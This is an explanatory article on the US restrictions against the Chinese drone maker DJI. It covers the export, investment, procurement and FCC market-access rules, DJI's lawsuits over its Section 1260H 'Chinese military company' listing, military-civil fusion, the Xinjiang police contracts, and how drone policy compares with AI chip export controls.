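# DJI as a case in US–China technology competition and AI export control policy

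## DJI and the US restrictions on it

DJI, short for Da-Jiang Innovations, is a privately held company in Shenzhen, China, and the world's largest maker of civilian drones. Since 2020 the US government has put it on four lists, and Congress has passed a law that singles it out. Drones are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so American lawmakers and think tanks often cite DJI when they argue about which technologies, including AI chips, the US should sell to China or buy from it. Critics also cite it as a case of security policy sheltering domestic firms.

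The US restrictions on DJI are a collection of rules under different laws, and most of them have never stopped an ordinary American from buying a DJI drone. People on both sides often talk about them as a single "DJI ban."

### What DJI makes and how large it is

DJI is best known for selling small folding camera drones to hobbyists, photographers and film crews. It also makes larger drones with thermal cameras, docking stations for unattended flights, crop sprayers, and handheld cameras. Much of the American argument over DJI concerns professional buyers. In *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban*, Timm (2026), who reports almost ten years of professional drone use, lists search and rescue, policing, firefighting and structural inspection among the jobs where a thermal camera on a drone is most useful.

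DJI's exact size is uncertain, but it is safe to say that it leads by a wide margin in small civilian drones, in the US and elsewhere, and that it still did in 2026 after more than five years of American restrictions. DJI does not publish annual accounts, so any revenue figure for 2025 in the press is an outsider's estimate. Market share figures vary mostly because people count different things. A July 2026 news report, *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026), puts DJI's share of US sales at more than half. Figures of 70 percent and up usually refer to consumer drones or to the world market, and some come from surveys from around 2020. None of these figures is a share of all drones, which include large military aircraft that DJI does not make.

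### Four kinds of restriction

Each type of US restriction on DJI limits a different activity. An export control limits what Americans may send to the company, an investment ban limits the money they may put into it, and a procurement ban limits what the government may buy from it. A market-access restriction limits what DJI may sell to anyone in the United States. This type came last and is the only one that affects ordinary buyers.

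| Kind | Measure and date | What it forbids | What it leaves legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Commerce Department's Entity List, December 2020 | Sending DJI specified American goods, software or technology without a licence | Buying, importing, reselling and flying DJI drones |
| Investment ban | Treasury Department's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, December 2021 | Trading by Americans in the company's public securities | Buying its products; other ordinary business |
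| Procurement ban | Section 1260H list, October 2022 | At first nothing; since June 30, 2026, new Pentagon contracts with DJI | Purchases by private buyers |
| Procurement ban | American Security Drone Act, December 2023 | Federal purchases of DJI drones, with exceptions; since December 2025, spending federal grants on them | Purchases with private, state or local money |
| Market-access restriction | Section 1709 of the defense act for fiscal 2025, December 23, 2024 | Nothing directly; it started a one-year clock toward the Covered List | All sales while the clock ran |
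| Market-access restriction | Federal Communications Commission's Covered List, December 22, 2025 | Approval of new DJI models, and therefore their import and sale | Import and sale of approved models; use of drones people already own |

The Entity List restricts sales to DJI, not purchases from it. An American chip company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to ship DJI a processor covered by the export rules, but an American shop does not need one to sell a DJI drone to a local customer. Commerce listed the company over its alleged part in surveillance in China. The measure was aimed at DJI's supplies, so DJI's American sales after 2020 are not evidence that the listing failed.

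The Treasury list had even less practical effect, because it bars Americans from trading in a company's publicly traded securities and DJI has no shares on any stock exchange. The restriction would matter if DJI tried to go public, but until then the listing mainly hurts the company's reputation.

The Section 1260H list is the Pentagon's annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist* (Fan, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dates DJI's first listing to October 2022. The company is still fighting the label in court. The listing initially carried no purchasing ban. Congress added one in the defense act for fiscal 2024, effective June 2026 for direct contracts and June 2027 for goods that reach the Pentagon through other suppliers. Congress can therefore add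 legal consequences to an existing listing without any new finding about the company.

### How Section 1709 worked

Section 1709 of the annual defense act, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2024, shifted the target of US restrictions from the government's own purchases to the whole American market. It named two Shenzhen drone makers, DJI and Autel Robotics, and also covered their affiliates and certain partners.

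Within one year, a national security agency had to decide whether the two companies' communications and video surveillance equipment posed an unacceptable risk to the United States. If an agency found such a risk, or if none made a decision by the deadline, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that use radio, had to put the equipment on its Covered List.

Several agencies were eligible to do the review, but Congress made no single one responsible for it. If none of them had acted by the deadline, DJI would have been listed, just as if an agency had found it dangerous. One can defend this as a way to force a slow bureaucracy to act, but such a listing would not have been evidence that anyone had examined a DJI drone and found something wrong.

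On December 21, 2025, two days before the deadline, an interagency group convened by the White House issued a much broader determination. According to an FCC fact sheet (2025), the group found unacceptable risks in drones and critical drone components from every foreign country, and included the Section 1709 equipment in the same finding. The FCC listed both the next day. The law firm Wiley called the listing unexpected in the title of its note to clients, *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *FCC bans import of foreign drones and critical components* points out that earlier restrictions centered on federal procurement, while this one reached public agencies, businesses and hobbyists. DJI sued over the decision in February 2026.

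DJI's drones are on the Covered List twice, once as foreign-made drones and once as the products of a company that Section 1709 names. The government has been making exceptions to the first entry. In January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on the Pentagon's "Blue UAS" list of vetted models (UAS stands for uncrewed aircraft system) and drones with enough American content to count as domestic. The Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can also clear individual foreign products. In June the FCC let in new Chinese toy drones. According to *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list* (Shepardson, 2026), the Pentagon had found that unsophisticated toys pose no security risk. These exemptions give a French or Japanese manufacturer some way back into the market, but DJI would apparently have to get past the second entry as well.

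### Why listing stops new models and spares old ones

The Covered List works through the FCC's routine process for authorizing equipment. Most wireless devices need this authorization before anyone may import, advertise or sell them in the United States, including drones, which receive commands and send back video by radio. Each authorization applies to a whole model, so a company can import as many units of an approved model as it likes.

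Listing affects only new applications for FCC authorization. The FCC may not authorize equipment on the list, so new models cannot lawfully be sold. A model approved before listing, for example in 2023, keeps its approval. The FCC could have revisited existing approvals when it wrote these rules in November 2022, but it chose to leave them in place. The rule does not restrict people from flying drones they already own, because it governs importing and marketing.

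On December 23, 2025, the FCC suspended processing of applications filed under DJI's own company codes, according to *The FCC has included some unmanned aerial systems (UAS) and critical components*, a notice from CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. This in effect freezes DJI's American product range. Its older products could stay on sale, but each year they would look more dated than those DJI sells elsewhere.

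By then the FCC could also restrict devices it had already authorized. Under a procedure it adopted in October 2025, it can ban the import and marketing of new units while leaving the authorization in force, so owners can keep using their devices. It must first publish a proposal and take comments. It first used the procedure on equipment from an earlier round of listings, including products of the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE and the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. The FCC published that proposal on March 27, 2026, and made its decision on June 26, and the ban took effect on July 16.

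### The 2026 proposals on approved equipment

The next day, July 17, the FCC issued its first proposal on drones, *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026). The proposal covers nine companies other than DJI and expressly exempts all other approved equipment, including equipment listed under Section 1709. DJI's approved models are therefore exempt, although the law firm Akin's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing* (2026) summarized the proposal as reaching equipment "produced by DJI".

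Eight of the nine are companies that the FCC suspects of selling DJI hardware under other names: Cogito, Fikaxo, Lyno Dynamics, Skyhigh Tech, Spatial Hover, SZ Knowact, WaveGo and Xtra. Much of its evidence comes from a drone news site, YouTube videos and Reddit threads. The stronger evidence comes from the companies' own applications, in which Lyno Dynamics, Skyhigh Tech and Spatial Hover filed technical documents that still carried the name or branding of a Section 1709 company. None of the eight answered the FCC's letters of inquiry. The FCC has a second ground for acting against the drones, because they are made in China or Malaysia and so count as foreign-made whoever designed them. Xtra sells handheld cameras, not drones, so the case against it depends on the link to DJI.

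The ninth company, XAG, is a Chinese maker of farm drones. The FCC included it because its drones are foreign-made and it had not kept its American legal contact up to date, but does not accuse it of copying anybody. XAG asked for 60 more days to answer two of the FCC's questions, saying that China's export controls might forbid it to hand over the information. The FCC replied in its notice that American law makes no exception for such restrictions.

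On August 10, the FCC proposed the same treatment for a tenth company, Anzu Robotics, an American firm whose drones come from Malaysia. The proposal came in a second notice in the same proceeding, also titled *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026). The FCC relied on a clause in Section 1709 that covers companies with a technology-sharing or licensing agreement with DJI.

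The FCC argues that SZ Knowact's Skyrover X1 appears to be a relabeled DJI Mini 4 Pro. If the proposal is adopted, these two notices together would take the Skyrover off the market but allow the Mini 4 Pro to stay. This makes sense as a way to stop DJI from getting around the freeze on new models, but not as a way to remove a dangerous drone from the market if the two drones are the same.

DJI's own products come in through the other proposal, the FCC's *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Foreign-Produced Military-Grade Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), of July 21. This one ignores the manufacturer and looks at what the drone can do. A foreign-made drone or component on the Covered List would count as "military-grade" if it met any one of seven tests:

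- a takeoff weight of 55 pounds or more
- the ability to spray pesticides and similar substances
- a thermal camera
- a LiDAR sensor, which measures distance with a laser
- being a docking station
- a design made specially to carry a defense article, such as a weapon
- the ability to fly in a coordinated swarm, light shows included

The LiDAR test accounts for most of the harm to DJI's consumer range, because the company now uses LiDAR to keep small drones from hitting trees. TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC* lists the Air 3S, the Avata 360, the Mini 5 Pro and the thermal-camera Mavic 3T among the models at risk. The Mini 5 Pro weighs about 250 grams, roughly a hundredth of the weight in the first test. The spraying test would cover nearly all crop-dusting drones.

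Timm suggests that the rules might even disable some features of drones already in use. The FCC's text rules this out and would let owners keep flying the drones they have. The rule also would not stop the federal government from continuing to import such drones for its own use.

According to Akin's lawyers, the proposal for the named companies has a deadline of 30 days after publication of a final decision, while the proposal for "military-grade" drones allows 180 days. The longer period is in tension with the FCC's reasoning in the Huawei case, where the agency acted quickly because advance warning might lead importers to rush in stock.

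Three groups, representing fuel and petrochemical manufacturers, emergency responders and commercial drone operators, asked the FCC for about a month more to comment on the proposed ban so they could work out what they would lose. On August 28, the FCC denied all three requests on national security grounds and kept the September 2 deadline (*Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Foreign-Produced Military-Grade UAS*, 2026). Nearly all the comments opposed the ban, according to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*. Most people who write to a regulator about drones use them, so the percentage is a poor guide to public opinion. The response of Skydio, DJI's main American rival, is perhaps more telling, because it would not fully endorse the plan either.

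The FCC took 91 days from proposal to decision in the Huawei case. At that pace, it would have settled both July proposals by late October. On December 1, 2026, Timm still described the capability rules as proposed, and there is no sign of a final decision on the named companies. Approved DJI models therefore remain legal to import and sell. Even if the FCC adopted the "military-grade" rule before the end of December, the 180-day period would allow sales of the affected models until about June 2027.

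## Military-civil fusion and the label "Chinese military company"

Military-civil fusion is China's state policy of sharing technology, money and people between its civilian economy and its military. American law has a category based on this policy, the "military-civil fusion contributor", but the two do not match well. A Chinese company can meet the criteria without ever having dealt with the Chinese army.

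According to a 2023 Pentagon report to Congress, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee made military-civil fusion a national strategy partly to overcome obstacles within the party and the state that were holding it back. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted the report in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), the first ruling in DJI's suit over the Section 1260H list. At the local level, the managers of a high-tech zone in Xi'an signed an agreement in 2016 to develop common standards for military and civilian industry and to transfer technology in both directions.

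Congress wrote the American category into the defense act for fiscal 2021. Under Section 1260H, a company operating in the United States is a "Chinese military company" if the Chinese army or a related body owns it, controls it or uses it as an agent. It also qualifies if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base." In the original text, contributors include companies that:

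- knowingly receive Chinese state assistance through science and technology efforts begun under the "military industrial planning apparatus"
- are affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- receive help or direction from the agency that oversees China's defense industry
- count as "defense enterprises" under a State Council definition
- are in, affiliated with or helped through a military-civil fusion enterprise zone
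- hold military production licences
- advertise on military procurement platforms
- meet none of these tests, but seem appropriate to the Secretary of Defense

A company counts as a military-civil fusion contributor if it meets any one of the criteria. A military production licence is good evidence that a company works for the army. A tie to the industry ministry is much weaker evidence, because the ministry also deals with civilian manufacturers.

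Congress widened the definition in December 2024, in the same defense act that contained Section 1709. It added companies affiliated with the Chinese army or with SASAC, the commission that manages the state's shareholdings. It also named two Chinese government awards, "Single Champion" and "Little Giant," as examples of relevant state assistance. Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that is also suing the Pentagon, said in a court filing that thousands of companies are Little Giants, including some that sell clothing and watches. The amendments also required the Pentagon to publish its reasons for listing each company.

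The list then grew from 134 companies in 2025 to 188 in June 2026, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) describes the additions as extending the list into consumer technology, online shopping and electric cars. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) includes AVIC, a state aircraft maker that builds fighter jets, but also Alibaba and the carmaker BYD. The only published justification for listing Autel Robotics, the other drone maker that Section 1709 names, is that it is a Little Giant.

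Calling DJI a Chinese military company could mean that the Chinese state helps it, that the state owns part of it, that its drones have military uses, or that it works for the Chinese military. The evidence is very strong for military uses and reasonable for state help. At least one state investor seems to have held shares in DJI, but nobody has shown that the state controls it. The public evidence that DJI works for the military is thin, though the Pentagon may have more that is classified.

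### State help

The Pentagon's public case that DJI receives military-linked assistance rests on an award from China's National Development and Reform Commission, which recognized DJI in December 2020 as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers." The commission is an economic planning agency, but it also plans for defense mobilization, so the Pentagon counts it as part of the military planning apparatus. DJI did not dispute that description on appeal.

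A Chinese article about the award lists benefits that include tax breaks, money from state investment funds, and cash subsidies of up to 5 to 15 million yuan (roughly $700,000 to $2 million). DJI's lawyers told the appeals court that the company had never received help through the program. The court still upheld the Pentagon's finding on August 14, 2026, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Judge Garcia, 2026). It thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI was collecting the benefits, partly because the same article described DJI's long history of applying for and receiving other subsidies.

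The ruling is only modest evidence that DJI received the money. A court will uphold this kind of finding if a reasonable person could have reached it, even if the judges would have decided differently. Neither ruling cites a record of a payment to DJI under the program.

The cash would also be very small for a company of DJI's size. If DJI takes in 20 billion yuan a year, which is lower than most recent outside estimates, a subsidy of 5 million yuan would be 0.025 percent of its annual revenue, and 15 million would be 0.075 percent. This leaves out tax breaks and investment funds, for which there are no figures, and DJI's other subsidies. The article claims that DJI successfully applied for hundreds of these in 2020. State support as a whole may therefore have mattered to DJI, but the cash from this one award could hardly have made much difference. The size does not matter legally, because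 Section 1260H sets no minimum amount.

DJI's better argument is that the award has little to do with the military. It told the district court that companies in the program make products such as cars, dishwashers and sausages. The judge replied that the law does not require the assistance to be military, as long as the military planning apparatus started the program that provides it.

DJI also argued that the Pentagon has not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, even though they have the same recognition and make products with military applications. The appeals court rejected this argument for two reasons. The facts about these companies were not in the official record, and even if DJI had the facts right, the Pentagon had never considered the three companies and chosen not to list them. An agency must explain why it treats similar cases differently, but it does not have to investigate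 every comparable company before it lists one.

This seems right as a rule for agencies, since otherwise the Pentagon could hardly list anyone. But it does not explain how DJI differs from a German carmaker with the same award. The district judge distinguished them by holding that a listed company must also contribute to China's defense industrial base, but the appeals court reversed that part of his ruling.

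### State ownership

When the Pentagon relisted DJI in January 2025, it also called DJI a state-owned entity. It named three state-backed investors, China Chengtong, Guangdong Hengjian and SDIC Unity Capital, but did not know how much any of them had invested.

The district court accepted that Chengtong had some stake in DJI, based on press reports and a commercial database that still listed Chengtong as an investor in 2024. But it rejected the claim that the state owned DJI, because it read "owned" in Section 1260H as requiring some degree of control. The Pentagon had no evidence of the size of Chengtong's stake or of any role in DJI's decisions.

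DJI's head of investor relations gave a different account in a sworn statement, saying that Chengtong had stopped being an investor by June 2023, that Guangdong Hengjian had never been one, and that SDIC had been a passive investor in a fund run by an American company. The judge could not consider the statement in deciding whether the Pentagon's finding had enough support, because it was not in the record the Pentagon had used.

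The judge found that the Pentagon had failed to prove that the Chinese government controls DJI, but he did not find that there was no such control, and he upheld the listing on other grounds. DJI (2025) overstated the ruling by presenting it as confirmation that the government does not control the company and that the company has no ties to the military.

### Military uses and work for the military

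Both Russia and Ukraine have used DJI drones in their war, and soldiers have modified some of them to carry small explosives. DJI acknowledges that its technology is used in armed conflict, but says it makes no military drones, prohibits the use of its products in combat, and suspended sales to its business partners in both countries.

The district judge called DJI's policy "irrelevant" because the drones have military applications whether or not the company approves. This is a fair point about whether the drones are useful to an army, since soldiers can get consumer drones from a shop or reseller and a policy does little to stop them. The policy matters more to whether DJI works for a military. The judge noted that the Pentagon had not found that DJI designed or marketed its drones for military use.

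The judge treated Russian and Ukrainian soldiers' use of DJI drones as evidence that DJI contributes to China's defense industry. Under the judge's reasoning, a company contributes if its technology has "substantial military application or benefit," even if it has never supplied the Chinese army. Military-civil fusion is meant to draw on companies outside the traditional defense sector. DJI objected that a test based on dual use has no limit, and the judge agreed that a merely possible military use would not be enough. But "substantial" does not narrow the test much. Trucks, batteries and phones are all very useful to armies, so a company that makes them could meet the same test.

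The appeals court reversed this part of the decision without ruling on whether the test was right. The Pentagon's report has a section titled "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base," but the public version redacts everything below the heading. The district judge had not read the classified version and had relied on other parts of the report and on arguments from the government's lawyers. Courts may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave, and the redacted reasons might have nothing to do with Ukraine. The appeals court therefore sent the question back to the district court, which may now read the classified text.

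The court also left open whether the law requires a separate finding of contribution. It assumed so because both sides did. If a later court rules that no such finding is required, recognition as a technology center alone could make a company a "Chinese military company," and DJI's comparison with Volkswagen would become much more troubling.

Less public evidence links DJI drones to Chinese forces than to the war in Ukraine. Neither ruling mentions a purchase of DJI drones by the Chinese army. When the Treasury Department put DJI on its investment list in 2021, it said the company had provided drones to the police in Xinjiang, who used them to surveil Uyghurs. That charge is serious, but it concerns domestic repression more than military power. Purchases alone would prove little about DJI's relationship with the buyer, since American police and fire departments buy the same drones. A contract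 to develop a military model would be much better evidence.

### The grounds in the June 2026 list

The Pentagon published a new list in June 2026, while the appeals court was considering the older listing. This time it had to give public reasons, which Garcia quotes in full. The Pentagon now describes DJI as "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC and "directly affiliated" with both the industry ministry and the People's Armed Police. It also says DJI received assistance through several designations, including one as a Single Champion, and is in or affiliated with a military-civil fusion zone.

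The tie to the People's Armed Police would be the most important of these if the Pentagon could prove it, because this paramilitary force answers to the Central Military Commission, which also commands the army. But the notice gives no details, and "affiliated" could mean anything from joint development to a much looser association.

Three of the other grounds resemble claims that the district judge rejected in 2025. Instead of state ownership, the Pentagon now alleges indirect affiliation with SASAC, which should be easier to prove. As evidence of a link to the industry ministry, the Pentagon had earlier cited a DJI employee, also a university professor, who had worked on a ministry project, and DJI's help in drafting a safety standard for civilian drones. The judge did not think this amounted to a close relationship.

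The Pentagon made basic mistakes in its earlier case about the fusion zone. It appeared to confuse two zones in Xi'an, and it implied that a DJI headquarters was in one of them, though the building is in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away. However, DJI had stated in its own complaint that it rents office space in the Xi'an zone that does count as a fusion zone. The judge could not rely on this because the Pentagon had not used it in making its decision. The Pentagon could use it now, so this ground may well succeed the second time. Renting an office there would still be weak evidence of military work, since by DJI's account many American companies are in the zone too.

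The appeals court said it was unclear whether the new reasons had factual support or would be enough to sustain the listing. DJI stayed on the list after the August ruling (DroneLife, 2026), and there is no sign of a later decision in its case.

### Hesai and WuXi AppTec

Two other Chinese companies did better in court that August, for reasons that help to explain DJI's position.

Hesai makes LiDAR sensors, mostly for cars. On August 18, four days after the DJI decision, the same appeals court ruled in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) that the Pentagon had violated Hesai's right to due process. The court held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the listing final. It did not decide whether the evidence was sufficient, and it left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrects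 the procedure.

DJI had also complained about the lack of notice, but it lost because it argued its case differently from Hesai. To have a right to be heard, a company must show more than damage to its reputation. Hesai pointed out that listing automatically excludes it from certain government contracts, and the court agreed that this was enough. DJI argued only that the stigma had largely shut it out of its business, which is hard to maintain for a company that calls itself the market leader. The court rejected that argument without finding that the Pentagon had treated DJI fairly.

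The case of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company, was about the facts. The Pentagon's whole published justification was a single sentence, which said that SASAC indirectly owned the company and that it had indirect ties to the army and to the defense industry agency. On August 7, a district judge blocked the listing for the duration of the lawsuit, finding all three claims deficient. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes what had gone wrong:

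- The Pentagon thought that a state-owned aviation group held 5.32 percent of WuXi. In fact, 5.32 percent was the share of one fund's portfolio that was in WuXi stock. The group's actual stake was about 0.001 percent, worth around $200,000.
- The alleged link to the defense industry agency came from a list of approved drug studies in which WuXi appeared only as an outside laboratory.
- The alleged link to the army was a study at a military hospital. A WuXi subsidiary was again the outside laboratory, and the applicant was a European drug company.

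The Pentagon removed WuXi from the list in November "without prejudice" to listing it again, according to the Global Times article *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026).

WuXi's success is a reason to be careful with the one-sentence justifications in the June list, including the claim about the People's Armed Police, though it does not show that the Pentagon is wrong about DJI. WuXi could refute the Pentagon's reasons because it could see them. DJI has not been able to do this with the most important finding in its case, because the reasons for that finding are still secret.

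### How far fusion works in practice

A broad legal category would be less of a problem if most Chinese technology companies served the military, but researchers disagree about how many do.

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), argue that American officials often treat military-civil fusion as already achieved when it is still an ambition. In their view, Chinese leaders keep pushing for fusion partly because the civilian and military sectors have worked together poorly. Private companies that want defense work still face serious barriers, and state-owned defense groups have long had the advantage.

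Newer procurement evidence suggests that fusion has made some progress. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou studied more than 2,800 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024. The traditional defense sector still led, but many newer companies with no reported state ownership also won contracts. These findings make it harder to dismiss fusion as a slogan. They also suggest that it is useful to check which companies have contracts instead of assuming that all of them serve the military.

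People who see fusion as pervasive can reply that contracts are the wrong test. China's government has great power over private companies, and a 2017 law requires organizations to assist state intelligence work. DJI might do nothing for the army today and still turn its factories over to military production in a war. This is a reasonable worry, particularly because DJI can make so many small drones. But the state could demand the same of any manufacturer in China, including one with no state awards and no office in Xi'an.

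## Drones, chips and surveillance AI in one argument

American officials first grouped DJI with Chinese chip and AI companies in two listings, in December 2020 and December 2021. In the first, they accused DJI, in general terms, of enabling human rights abuses in China or helping repressive governments abroad. In the second, they accused it of providing drones that police used to surveil Uyghurs. They did not describe any work by DJI for the Chinese military in either listing. Lawmakers and think tanks later made a broader argument, treating drones, AI chips and facial recognition as versions of one problem. This argument works fairly well for chips but less well for drones, mainly because the concern about chips is that China can buy them, whereas the concern about DJI is that Americans buy its products.

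### The listings of 2020 and 2021

On December 18, 2020, the Commerce Department added 77 companies, institutes and individuals to the Entity List, giving its reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020). One of the companies was China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, which Commerce listed because of China's military-civil fusion policy and evidence of SMIC's dealings with "entities of concern in the Chinese military industrial complex."

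Commerce gave a different reason for listing DJI. It grouped the company with a genetics firm and two others, and wrote that the four had enabled "wide-scale human rights abuses" through genetic collection or high-technology surveillance, "and/or" helped China export items that aid repressive governments. It did not specify which of these DJI had done, and it did not mention military-civil fusion.

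Oddly, DJI got stricter licence terms than SMIC. Commerce presumes it will refuse a licence to send DJI any item covered by the export rules, except items for dealing with infectious disease. For SMIC, it presumes refusal only for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometers or below, and reviews all other items case by case.

A year later, the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* named DJI with seven companies that were already on the Entity List. Three of the seven, Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu, make facial-recognition software. The South China Morning Post's *US sanctions DJI and AI firms including Megvii* said the action mostly targeted AI and cloud-computing developers, which made DJI, a drone maker, an exception.

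Treasury called all eight companies part of "the Chinese Military-Industrial Complex," but it described military work by only one, the supercomputer maker Dawning. It accused the facial-recognition companies of developing software to pick out Uyghurs or other minorities. It accused DJI of providing drones to the Xinjiang police, but did not allege that DJI had designed anything for the purpose. Supplying a general tool to an abusive police force is bad, but it differs from writing software that recognizes people by ethnicity.

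### DJI and the police in Xinjiang

*DJI's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan* (Setiwaldi, 2024), a briefing for the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project, is the most detailed public account. In 2017, DJI agreed to partner with Xinjiang's public security department on projects for that year and the next. It announced the partnership, then deleted the announcement after Bloomberg asked about it. Between 2019 and 2022, Xinjiang police departments placed seven orders for DJI products, worth nearly $300,000 in total. Tenders worth another $47,000 sought DJI drones for the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organization that runs internment camps. A video posted on YouTube in 2019, filmed with a DJI drone, shows police moving hundreds of blindfolded and shackled men outside a train station.

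DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, said the company "had nothing to do with the treatment of Uighurs in Xinjiang." This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 partnership, unless he meant only that DJI did not decide how the police used its drones.

Setiwaldi also claims that DJI tailored its products to surveilling Uyghurs, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Police can buy ordinary drones, and the video shows only that somebody flew one. The partnership is more damaging than the purchases because DJI entered into it directly with the police.

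An export control is a reasonable way to keep American parts out of drones that the Xinjiang police fly. A ban on selling DJI drones to American farmers does not take any drones away from the police, though it could put financial pressure on DJI.

### How the comparison spread

The Xinjiang charge soon appeared in arguments for other restrictions. According to Setiwaldi, Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, cited the Treasury listing when he called for adding DJI to the Covered List. In April 2023, the Republican congresswoman Elise Stefanik sponsored the Countering CCP Drones Act, which would have added DJI to the list alongside Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua.

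Think tanks have made the comparison for different reasons:

- The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, stresses state control. FDD's *5 Things to Know About Chinese Drone Company DJI* (2024) puts the company in the same category as TikTok and Huawei and presents it as an example of "the fusion of China's economic ambitions with its strategic military buildup."
- The Special Competitive Studies Project, which studies technology competition with China, is more concerned with dependence. SCSP's *Commercial Drones* (2025) warns of "Beijing's readiness to use supply chain dependencies as leverage."
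- The Foundation for American Innovation's *These Are Not Your Drones* (2023) emphasizes American money. Sequoia China led a $30 million investment in DJI in 2014, and the American firm Accel led one of $75 million in 2015. The article argues that DJI needed American venture capital to become a giant.

Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry, discussed DJI in the Financial Times in early January 2026. According to the drone news site DroneXL, he argued that DJI's scale lets it spread the cost of specialized chips and other parts over far more drones than its rivals can. He also pointed out that Malaysia's drone exports to the United States in 2024 were worth three times China's. He took this as evidence that Chinese drone makers had avoided tariffs by moving production, and suggested that import bans would be harder to get around.

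### The argument and its premises

People rarely set out the whole argument for treating drones, chips and surveillance AI alike, but it usually amounts to this:

1. Civilian technology reaches China's military.
2. Chinese companies cannot refuse their government.
3. Sellers and regulators cannot reliably tell civilian users from military ones.
4. Therefore, the United States must control whole classes of products.

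**Civilian technology reaches the military.** The best evidence is about chips. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) draws on procurement documents in which the Chinese military requests American-designed chips. The documents also repeatedly mention DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trains its models on American hardware.

One could object that armies use nearly every useful civilian product, so the important question is how much an export control would deny them. Bresnick partly agrees, because some military AI, especially image recognition, does not need advanced chips. But he argues that training large language models and combining data from many sensors do need them, and that China cannot make enough.

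This reply does not apply to DJI, because the Chinese army can buy DJI drones at home whatever the United States does. An American import ban can reduce DJI's revenue and scale, which might matter in a long war, but it does not keep any technology from the army.

FDD argues that Chinese companies cannot refuse the state, citing China's 2017 intelligence law, its 2021 data law and the Communist Party cells inside DJI. But a government's power to compel a company is not evidence that it has done so. In DJI's defense, DroneXL cites reviews by the consultancies Booz Allen Hamilton in 2020 and FTI in 2022 and 2024, which found no evidence of data going to China in the setups they tested.

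Supporters of the restrictions can answer that a later software update could change what a drone sends, and that a company under a secret order could not tell its customers. This is a good reason to worry about drones near power plants or military bases, but a weaker one to worry about drones used to film weddings.

The chip trade offers some evidence that Chinese companies obey Beijing even when it hurts their business. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes how Beijing restricted their imports of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI processor, while their need for computing power was growing. Obeying a public import rule is less troubling than helping with espionage, but it suggests that the companies' commercial interests alone will not protect foreign customers.

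In its chip policy, the US government assumes that screening can work to some extent, even if nobody can reliably tell the users apart. Since January 2026 it has considered licences for H200 sales to China, on condition that the buyer screens its users and the chips do not go to the military.

But people do get around the screening. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Even perfect screening would not stop the army from adopting a model that a civilian company had trained on its chips. This is probably the best argument for controlling AI chips as a class, but it doesn't apply to DJI's American sales, where the customer might be a fire department.

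Bresnick supports controls on whole classes of products. Critics say that such broad controls give China more reason to make its own chips. Bresnick replies that Beijing will subsidize domestic chips anyway, because it knows that Washington could cut off its supply at any time. On this view, controls delay China's progress, and pausing them would not persuade Beijing to end the subsidies.

Even if that is right, how the government defines the class matters. Its chip rules use performance measures. The FCC's December 2025 listing used the country of manufacture, so it at first covered even toy drones. The FCC's July 2026 proposal on "military-grade" drones is closer to the chip rules because it is based on what a drone can do.

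### Who holds the chokepoint

A chokepoint is a product or input with so few suppliers outside one country that the country can gain leverage by withholding it. The United States and its allies have one in advanced chips. Bresnick writes that Huawei will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, equal to less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. China still depends on foreign companies for the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Washington cannot manage this chokepoint alone, since even Nvidia's H200 is made in Taiwan.

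For small drones, it is the US that depends on China. In October 2024, China cut off Skydio's battery supply, and the company had to ration batteries to one per drone. American drone makers also rely on China for motors. Barring DJI from the US market does not remove this dependence, because China could still cut off American manufacturers that use its batteries.

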